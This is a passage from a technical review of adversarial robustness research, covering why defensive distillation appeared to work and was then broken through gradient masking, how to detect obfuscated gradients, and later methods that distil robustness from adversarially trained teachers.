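| $T = 5$ | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| $T = 10$ | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| $T = 20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| $T = 40$ | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| $T = 50$ | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| $T = 100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The 0.45% success rate on MNIST is four successes in 900 attempts. The differences between $T = 20$ and $T = 100$ amount to fewer than ten attempts, which is too few to show which temperature is best. The CIFAR-10 figures are not entirely consistent, since elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 16.76% at $T = 20$, down from 89.9% without distillation. These discrepancies matter little given the size of the overall drop.

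Papernot and colleagues noticed that the success rate levels off at high temperatures. They suggested that this happens once the teacher's probabilities are almost even, because raising the temperature further then changes little. On CIFAR-10 the highest probability averaged 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$. Perfectly even probabilities would each be 0.1.

These success rates are per attempt, not per image, so they can't be converted into robust accuracy. At $T = 100$ on CIFAR-10, 46 attempts succeeded across 100 images. Depending on how those successes were distributed, between six and 46 of the images had an adversarial example.

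In the row for $T = 1$, the student already learns from its teacher's probabilities, yet the attack succeeded nearly as often as without distillation on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10. This doesn't refute the argument from soft labels, because a confident teacher's labels at $T = 1$ are nearly the same as ordinary ones. In another test, Papernot and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with fixed values, 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for each of the others. The attack then succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST, which they took as evidence that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes matter.

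Papernot and colleagues did not report a more direct test, which would have been to train a network on ordinary labels at a high temperature and run it at temperature 1. This would show whether the second network is needed. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes networks trained at high temperature without a teacher, and claims they have "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks that accept any wrong class. If the claim holds, temperature alone can defeat such attacks, though it may not make adversarial examples rarer.

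### Accuracy, gradients and the number of changed features

Distillation did little harm to accuracy on ordinary inputs. At $T = 20$ accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10, and at no temperature did it fall by more than 1.37 points. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, later rebuilt the MNIST network independently and found a similar drop, from 99.4% to 99.1% at $T = 100$. The small gain on CIFAR-10 may be chance, but a real gain is plausible, because Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, found that students could be clearly more accurate than teachers of the same size.

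The most striking result concerned the gradients. Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the output's derivatives at each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Average derivative | No distillation | Distillation, $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 images | 172 images |
| Below $10^{-40}$ | 8 images | 7,908 images |

They summed this up as a reduction by a factor of more than $10^{30}$ and took it as evidence that distillation makes the learned function smoother. The number is less impressive than it looks because their software used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$. For most images the computed gradient was practically zero, which doesn't show how far the input is from the decision boundary.

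The distilled networks were also very confident, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that soft labels prevent overconfidence. Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability of the correct class over the CIFAR-10 images, counting wrong answers as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. Since the accuracy at $T = 20$ was 81.39%, the network's average confidence in its correct answers must have been about 99.6%.

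They measured robustness by the average number of features that the attack had to change. On MNIST, this number rose by 790%, from 1.55% of the pixels (about 12) to 13.79% (about 108) at $T = 20$. The paper's summary of results has 14.08% instead of 13.79%. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 556%, from 0.39% of the features (about 12) to 2.56% (about 79) at $T = 50$.

The MNIST figure is hard to interpret because it is so close to the attack's limit of 112 pixels. Fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded at $T = 20$, so the average probably consists mostly of attempts that stopped at the limit. If so, it mainly reflects that limit, and the nearest adversarial example could be much closer than the figure suggests.

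All of these results depend on a single attack. Papernot and colleagues said that the defence might still be vulnerable to others, including the fast gradient sign method. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested that method on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, it fooled the ordinary network on 88.03% of them and the distilled network, at $T = 100$, on less than 1.5%. This extended the result to a second norm, but the test did not include an attack that works where the gradient has vanished.

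Papernot and colleagues also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence by modifying the saliency-map attack.

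## Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation made attacks fail by removing the gradients they followed, but it left the adversarial examples roughly where they were. Carlini and Wagner found this in 2016 by tracing the saliency-map attack's failure to the size of the distilled network's logits. When they corrected for that size, the attack worked again.

### Large logits and a saturated softmax

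During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature. Training at $T = 100$ therefore produces logits about 100 times as large as usual, because the correct class would not otherwise get a probability near 1. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the ten logits for MNIST digits. The sum averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at $T = 100$. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these large logits.

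Suppose the correct class's logit is 500 higher than another class's. This gap is large, but some gaps of this size are plausible because the sums varied so much between digits (their standard deviation was 457). At $T = 1$ the other class has a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. Dividing the logits by 100 reduces the gap to 5, and the other class gets a probability of about 0.007.

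With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the logits has the same size as the other class's probability. When the gap exceeds about 104, the computer stores that probability as zero, so the gradient is also zero and an attack that follows it never changes the original image.

Since the network gives the same label at either temperature, an attacker can compute gradients at $T = 100$ and use the resulting image against the network at $T = 1$.

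### Repairing the saliency-map attack

The saliency-map attack originally used the derivatives of the logits. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had switched to the derivatives of the softmax probabilities for distilled networks. That version of the attack failed because the softmax saturates in these networks, which makes the derivatives vanish.

The version of the attack that uses logits also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner point out that it treats all changes in the logits as equally important. If changing a pixel raises a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90, the class's probability stays practically zero, but the attack may reject the pixel even though changing it would help. Carlini and Wagner argue that the larger logits of distilled networks magnify this flaw. Size alone can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every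 logit by 100 also multiplies every derivative by 100 and leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. The distilled network's logits must also differ from the ordinary network's in their relative sizes or slopes.

The repaired attack divides the logits by $T$, applies the softmax, and uses the derivatives of the resulting probabilities $\hat F$. It also changes one pixel at a time instead of two. For a target class $t$, it picks the pixel $p$ with the largest value of

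$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p}.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero. The rule therefore just picks the pixel that most raises the target's probability.

On MNIST at $T = 100$, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time, compared with 0.45% for the attack in the original tests. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, which Carlini and Wagner give as 4.7% of the image, though they divide by 768 pixels and an MNIST image has 784. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The distilled network looks easier to fool by these figures, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

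### Attacks that bypass the softmax

In a longer paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks that don't use the softmax at all. For a target class $t$, the $L_2$ version looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $z_i$ are the logits. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is positive while another class leads the target and zero once the target has caught up. The constant $c$ balances the size of the change against success, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works. A difference between logits has a usable slope however large the logits are, so saturation doesn't affect it.

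The other two versions adapt this search. The $L_0$ version repeatedly excludes the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. The $L_\infty$ version penalises only changes above a threshold, which it lowers by a tenth after each success.

Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks and networks distilled at $T = 100$, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every attack succeeded. The table gives the average size of the change to the image for a randomly chosen target class, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

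| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The 100% success rate alone proves little, because these attacks have no fixed budget and would eventually fool a fairly robust network too. The size of the changes they needed is more informative. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, and describe their $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks as slightly worse on distilled networks. That is fair for MNIST, where the changes grew by an eighth to a quarter. On CIFAR-10, however, the $L_2$ distance nearly doubled and the $L_\infty$ distance grew by about three quarters. Some of this increase may be chance, since no figures are given for the variation between training runs. Even if the increase is real,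 the protection is modest, because an $L_\infty$ change of 0.023 is about 6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, still within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8.

They also trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old saliency-map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. Under the new $L_2$ attack, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05, so raising the temperature did not move the adversarial examples further away. The slightly greater distance on MNIST in the table therefore probably has another cause, such as the soft labels or chance.

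An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by crafting examples on an ordinary network and transferring them. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the ordinary network's mistake more confident, because the target class must lead by at least $\kappa$. Between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of MNIST, the success rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about 20. When the second network was distilled, reaching 100% required a $\kappa$ of 40, so distillation makes transfer somewhat harder but doesn't prevent it. A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger change to the image, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how large the changes were at 40.

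### The fast gradient sign puzzle

The fast gradient sign method fails on distilled networks because the gradient is zero, and dividing the logits by $T$ should make the attack work. Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remains effective even with this change, and say they can't explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST experiment, but that paper doesn't mention dividing the logits, so it is unclear what evidence supports the result.

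Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, offer an account based on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct class, while a targeted attack reduces the loss for a chosen wrong class. For the usual loss, the derivative with respect to logit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = P_i - y_i,$$

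where $P_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the class whose loss the attack uses and 0 for the rest.

A saturated network gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. In an untargeted attack, the derivatives are $1 - 1 = 0$ for the correct class and $0 - 0 = 0$ for the others, so the attack has no gradient to follow. In a targeted attack, the derivative is $0 - 1 = -1$ for the target and $1 - 0 = 1$ for the correct class. The attack therefore has a strong gradient for raising the target's logit and lowering the correct class's, without dividing anything by $T$.

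Katzir and Elovici attacked networks that had been distilled at $T = 30$ to tell two MNIST digits apart. The untargeted fast gradient sign method and its iterated form mostly failed, but the targeted versions of both succeeded. They conclude that Carlini and Wagner's attacks broke the defence because they were targeted, not because they were sophisticated.

Because the experiment uses only two classes, lowering the probability of one is the same as raising the probability of the other. In exact arithmetic, the targeted and untargeted one-step attacks would therefore produce identical images, so the difference between them must come from rounding. This supports the diagnosis of saturation but contradicts Katzir and Elovici's claim to have proved that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack for each wrong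 class and keep the result that changes the image least.

The saliency-map attack is targeted too, and it failed. Katzir and Elovici explain that it also searches for features that lower the probability of the correct class, and that it finds none and stops when the derivative of that probability is zero.

Katzir and Elovici's account doesn't fully solve Carlini and Wagner's puzzle. Carlini and Wagner define the fast gradient sign method with a target class, so by this reasoning it should have worked on distilled networks from the start. The way the software calculates the loss could matter, because a program that rounds the target's probability to zero before taking its logarithm loses the derivative of −1. Katzir and Elovici didn't examine this or test dividing the logits.

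They ran the test missing from the original study by training a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched the two-stage procedure in accuracy and resistance to attack, although they give no figures. The apparent protection therefore came mainly from the change of temperature, and soft labels added little.

The paper's title refers to a bolder conclusion, that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making the network unable to learn. This doesn't follow from the argument that training and targeted attacks use the same gradient. Both use the derivatives with respect to the logits, but training propagates them back to the weights, while an attack propagates them back to the pixels. A network's logits can respond strongly to changes in its weights and only weakly to small changes in the pixels. Adversarially trained networks, for example,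 can learn and still resist many targeted attacks.

### The replies of Papernot and McDaniel

Papernot and McDaniel published their fast-gradient-sign results in July 2016, the same month as Carlini and Wagner's first paper, and didn't mention that the defence had been broken. A year later, in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel conceded that attackers could evade the defence by transferring examples from an undefended substitute or by using optimisation attacks like those of Carlini and Wagner. They attributed the second weakness to gradient masking, writing that the defence destroys the gradients that attacks need but doesn't reduce the model's error.

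Their new version keeps the two networks but drops the high temperature:

1. Train the first network on ordinary labels at temperature 1.
2. Run it 20 times on each training image, each time with a random selection of its neurons switched off, and measure how much the logits vary. This variance $\sigma$ serves as a measure of uncertainty.
3. Give the image a new label that splits the probability between its correct class and an extra "outlier" class. The outlier class gets $0.9\,\sigma/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest variance in the set, and the correct class gets the rest.
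4. Train the second network on these labels, also at temperature 1, with an added penalty meant to protect against very small changes.

An image with half the maximum variance, for example, gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The intention is that the second network will assign unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial ones, to the outlier class. (The formula for the penalty probably contains sign errors. As printed, it is constant for every correctly classified image and so has no effect on training there.)

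Little of the original method remains. The new labels don't indicate which wrong classes resemble the correct one, although Papernot and colleagues had earlier argued that this information mattered.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the new version on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of unaltered digits as outliers. Without the defence, the fast gradient method fooled the network on 90.8% of digits, the saliency-map attack on 92.2%, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's on 96.0%. When the $L_2$ size of the change was below 4, the defended network classified a large share of the first two attacks' examples either correctly or as outliers. The defence still had a gap against the optimisation attack when the attacker set $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5.

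Examples transferred from other networks did about as much damage as white-box attacks, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that the new version is less likely to mask its gradients. They called the evaluation preliminary. It covers one easy data set and includes no attack designed against the uncertainty labels, so it doesn't establish that the new version is robust.

### Text classifiers

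Researchers have also tried the original method on text. In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) applied it to convolutional networks that sort news articles into four categories or classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and trained the second network mostly on soft labels, giving the ordinary labels a small weight.

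The attack ranks the words of a text by the size of their gradients and works down the list. It deletes adverbs. For other words, it substitutes a synonym, a common typing error or a word typical of one category, or it inserts a new word. Inserting "Yukos", the name of an oil company, into a report on Olympic basketball changed the report's classification from sports to world news. The ranges in the table cover the four temperatures.

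| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |
| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

Distillation barely reduced the attack's success, though the attack needed somewhat more changes. Distillation also lowered accuracy on the film reviews by at least six points. Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking offers little protection here because the attack uses gradients only to decide which words to try first. It never adds them to the input, so small gradients are as useful as large ones. Even if some gradients had rounded to zero and spoiled the ranking, the attack could have kept trying words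 until the label changed. That would increase the number of changes without preventing success, which fits the table.

### The same effect in 2025

Recent surveys treat the method differently. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the original drop in attack success as a "remarkable improvement". *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Carlini's work as showing that defensive distillation isn't enough on its own, and recommends combining it with other defences such as adversarial training.

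The underlying effect has also reappeared without a teacher. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks on ordinary labels at various temperatures and attacked them at temperature 1. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for both attacks:

| Training temperature | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
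|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At $T = 100$, PGD lowers accuracy by less than one point, to 94.29%. This is suspicious because the network was not trained on adversarial examples, yet its accuracy is about 19 points above the leading CIFAR-10 result of 2024 under AutoAttack. The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between temperatures 10 and 30 is also suspicious. Real robustness would be unlikely to appear so suddenly, but rounding could produce such a jump when the gaps between logits become large enough.

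Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at temperature 1 doesn't diminish the gradients and so measures the network's true sensitivity. The saturation example implies the opposite, because at temperature 1 the large logits make the gradient vanish. They also observe that PGD hardly changes the logits of networks trained at high temperatures, which is what would happen if the attack had barely started.

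The Carlini–Wagner attack leaves far less accuracy, 37.32%, but even that probably overstates robustness. This version of the attack was weak, since it left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy when PGD left it with none. Xuan and colleagues concede that their networks don't withstand targeted attacks. They exclude two of AutoAttack's components, arguing that these target a chosen wrong class and so aren't truly untargeted, but a real attacker has no reason to avoid such attacks.

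They also applied a high temperature to part of the loss in adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at a temperature of 1 to 49.16% at 70, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.4 points. This smaller gain could be real, but they tested it only with 20-step PGD, the attack that fails on their other networks.

### Signs of gradient masking

Defensive distillation was an early example of a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. Seven relied on unusable gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, without exceeding the limits on the attacker that each defence had set. They list five signs that attacks are failing for lack of a good gradient:

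- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Attacks still fail on some inputs when the size of the change has no limit.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more samples, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack, but transferred examples reduced this to 67%, and an attack using a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced it to 30%. Defensive distillation was also more vulnerable to transferred examples than to a white-box attack. Katzir and Elovici describe an experiment in which fast-gradient-sign examples built on an undistilled substitute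 fooled a distilled network most of the time, although the white-box version of that attack had almost always failed.

Anyone testing a sparse or distilled model can first compare its logits with those of the comparison network. If they are much larger, PGD on the usual loss may stall. Dividing them by a constant during the attack leaves every label unchanged, so any drop in accuracy under attack reveals gradient masking. Attacking the difference between two logits avoids the problem, and the tester should try every wrong class as a target. Either method would help show whether overconfidence explains the advantage of Sazdar and colleagues' 80%-sparse network at small perturbation budgets.

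For the transfer test, a pruned network's dense original or a distilled student's teacher is a natural substitute model. For the budget test, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attack turn every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes, a measured accuracy above 10% means the attack is failing.

A model can pass all five checks and still be fragile, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the checks may not catch every case. Rescaling logits fixes only saturation, so it would not have helped against stochastic activation pruning, whose gradients changed at random from one pass to the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. They also advise counting a model as robust on an image only if every attack tried on that image fails. If one attack fools the model on half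 the images and a second fools it on the other half, each alone suggests a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

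## Distilling robustness from an adversarially trained teacher

Robust distillation uses an adversarially trained teacher and trains the student on adversarial examples too, whereas defensive distillation used an ordinary teacher, which had no robustness to pass on. The student is usually much smaller than the teacher, so the method is an alternative to pruning. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarises a common view that the robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation transfers it efficiently to the student. The experiments support the claim about adversarial training more strongly than the claim about efficient transfer.

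Except where another data set is named, the results below are for CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

### Distilling on unaltered images only

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, first tested whether ordinary distillation passes robustness on. Their student was MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices with about 2.3 million parameters. It learned to match a teacher's probabilities on unaltered images and never saw an adversarial example. When the teacher was an ordinary ResNet-18, 20-step PGD reduced the student's accuracy to 0%, as one would expect after the failure of defensive distillation. Robust teachers gave mixed results:

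| Teacher | Teacher, unaltered | Teacher, PGD | Student, unaltered | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.5% | 44.5% | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 84.4% | 45.8% | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 85.6% | 21.7% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. It trains a network to label unaltered images correctly and to change its predicted probabilities as little as possible under attack.

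The first student kept most of its teacher's robustness, while the second kept almost none. The second student was eight points more accurate than its teacher on unaltered images, much like a normally trained network. This may be because its teacher was so confident on its own training images that its soft labels differed little from the correct labels. Goldblum and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but later work on overconfident teachers makes it plausible.

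The transfer was fragile in other ways too. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.4% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.3%. On CIFAR-10, giving the correct labels just 5% of the weight in the loss lowered the first student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 9.7%. Distilling on unaltered images is attractive mainly because it is fast. It took about 5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 41 for adversarial training.

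### Adversarially robust distillation

A student can match its teacher on every training image and still behave differently a short distance away. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the method that Goldblum and colleagues proposed, therefore trains the student at the points where it is weakest:

1. Run the robust teacher on an unaltered image $x$ and record its probabilities at temperature $t$.
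2. Attack the current student with ten steps of PGD to find a change $\delta$ that raises its loss on the correct label.
3. Run the student on $x + \delta$ and compare its probabilities with those the teacher gave for $x$.
4. Update the student to reduce the difference, and repeat with new attacks.

The student must give, on the altered image, the answer that the teacher gives on the unaltered one. The loss is

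$$\alpha t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\, T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t(x),\, y\big),$$

where $S^t$ and $T^t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature $t$, and $\ell$ is the usual loss on the correct label $y$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are the same. On CIFAR-10 Goldblum and colleagues set $t = 30$ and usually $\alpha = 1$, which removes the second term.

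Their experiments with MobileNetV2 let us separate the effect of the teacher from that of the adversarial examples. Both teachers in this table are ResNet-18s.

| Labels come from | Adversarial examples in training | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | no | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust teacher | no | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Data set (no teacher) | yes | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary teacher | yes | 84.2% | 44.6% |
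| Robust teacher | yes | 79.5% | 50.2% |

Most of the student's robustness came from training on adversarial examples. With them, a student reached 44.6% robust accuracy even when its teacher had no robustness of its own. Compared with training on the correct labels, using the robust teacher raised the student's robust accuracy by 3.3 points, while using the non-robust teacher lowered it by 2.3, so soft labels as such don't explain the gain.

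ARD also isn't cheaper than adversarial training, because the student still has to be attacked at every step, and both took about 41 hours. A fast version took 5 hours and reached 37.1%, well above the 23.1% of equally fast adversarial training. (The paper claims that this also beats the best student distilled on unaltered images, but the ResNet-18 teacher's student had 38.2%.)

Some students surpassed their teachers. A ResNet-18 distilled from another ResNet-18 reached 51.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with the teacher's 44.5%. But this teacher was weak. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) had 49.1% accuracy under a similar attack and was seven points more accurate than this teacher on unaltered images.

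### Robust soft labels

Zi and colleagues noticed that TRADES is already a kind of distillation, in which the network serves as its own teacher. ARD uses a better teacher but still relies on the correct labels when it attacks the student. Their own method, robust soft-label distillation (RSLAD), drops the correct labels altogether. The student minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), T(x)\big),$$

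where $x'$ is the altered image, within the budget, on which the student's probabilities differ most from $T(x)$. The temperature stays at 1. The best results came from giving the second term five times the weight of the first.

The teacher in the next table is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES. It has 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.08% under AutoAttack. The results for IAD, another distillation method, come from Zi and colleagues' reproduction.

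| Training | Teacher | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, unaltered | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | 83.38% | 45.83% | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | none | 81.93% | 49.23% | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| ARD | WideResNet | 83.93% | 49.19% | 83.20% | 48.34% |
| IAD | WideResNet | 83.24% | 49.10% | 81.91% | 48.40% |
| RSLAD | WideResNet | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.40% | 50.17% |

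The benefit of a teacher depends heavily on the baseline. RSLAD's ResNet-18 is 5.7 points more robust than one with standard adversarial training but only 2.3 points more robust than one trained with TRADES. ARD is no more robust than TRADES on ResNet-18, though it is two points more accurate on unaltered images. RSLAD also trained for 300 epochs, three times as long as the networks without a teacher. When TRADES also ran for 300 epochs, its best version reached 49.50%, two points below RSLAD.

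Zi and colleagues then ran RSLAD on a ResNet-18 with other kinds of soft label. Labels from an ordinary teacher gave 42.87% accuracy under AutoAttack. Smoothed labels, which move some probability from the correct class to the others, gave 47.88%, and labels from a robust teacher gave 51.49%. As in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, the useful information comes from the teacher's robustness.

The teacher's size mattered less. When the teacher was itself a ResNet-18, with 49.23% robust accuracy, the student reached 50.75%. Replacing this teacher with the much larger WideResNet added only 0.7 points, and Zi and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. Most of the gain over TRADES therefore doesn't require a large teacher.

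### Teachers that are wrong near the student's weak points

A robust teacher has trained on attacks against itself, which differ from the attacks against its student. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that the teacher classified fewer of the student's adversarial examples correctly as training went on, because the student became harder to fool and the attacks against it grew stronger.

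Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), lets the student rely partly on itself. They distinguish three cases:

- If the teacher is right on both the unaltered and the altered image, the student should trust it.
- If the teacher is right only on the unaltered image, the student should trust it partly.
- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on its own answer for the unaltered image.

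(They rule out a teacher that is wrong on the unaltered image but right on the altered one, since an attack can only make matters worse. But the attack is aimed at the student, so it could correct the teacher's mistake by accident.)

In practice a smooth weight replaces the three cases. If $p$ is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the altered image, the version of IAD based on ARD adds a term

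$$(1 - p^{\beta})\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), S(x)\big)$$

to the ARD loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting they used, the student's own answer gets a weight of 0.01 when $p = 0.9$, 0.21 when $p = 0.1$ and 0.37 when $p = 0.01$. The teacher's term keeps its full weight of 1, so even a teacher that is badly wrong has more influence than the student. For the first 60 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the student follows the teacher alone, because its own answers are not yet worth much.

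The gains were small. With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.47% for the TRADES-trained teacher, 49.92% for the ARD student and 50.17% for the IAD student. In Zi and colleagues' tests, which used a larger teacher, IAD was slightly worse than ARD with a ResNet-18 student. The diagnosis also applies only indirectly to ARD, because the ARD student copies the teacher's answer on the unaltered image, and that answer doesn't change as the attacks get stronger.

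Huang and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2023, adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD). According to *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024), the teacher helps generate the adversarial examples, and the student then learns the teacher's predictions on them. This slows training, since the large teacher has to run during every attack, but the extra time appears worthwhile when the teacher is suitable. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports that, with a teacher at 57.71% robust accuracy, ResNet-18 students reached 52.43% with AdaAD, 50.58% with RSLAD, 48.78% with ARD and 48.67% with IAD.

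### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Zi and colleagues found that the student's robustness rose and then fell as they used larger teachers, although one would expect a more robust teacher to produce a more robust student. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to teachers too complex for the student to learn from. Their evidence was weak, because the student's robust accuracy varied only between 50.27% and 51.49% across six teachers, and the two largest teachers came from another research group with its own training recipe.

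Lee and Chung found much larger differences when they used RSLAD to distil newer teachers into a ResNet-18. All four teachers in the table are WideResNets, and the last is the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The final column shows how much the student's accuracy under PGD fell from its peak during training to the end of training.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's fall from its best |
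|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |
| 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |

The most robust teacher produced a student almost 30 points less robust than itself. That student was also less robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which scored 46.46% in this study. The teacher's size can't explain this, because the smallest teacher produced the worst student and one of the largest produced a good one.

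The two bad teachers were much more confident than the good ones on the student's adversarial examples. Their labels were close to the correct labels, so their students overfitted much as students do in standard adversarial training. To test this explanation, Lee and Chung took the good teacher with 267 million parameters and mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into its predictions. The more confident the labels became, the more the student's predictions under attack depended on which images it was trained on, and the more it overfitted. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between teachers, because teachers differ in many other ways.

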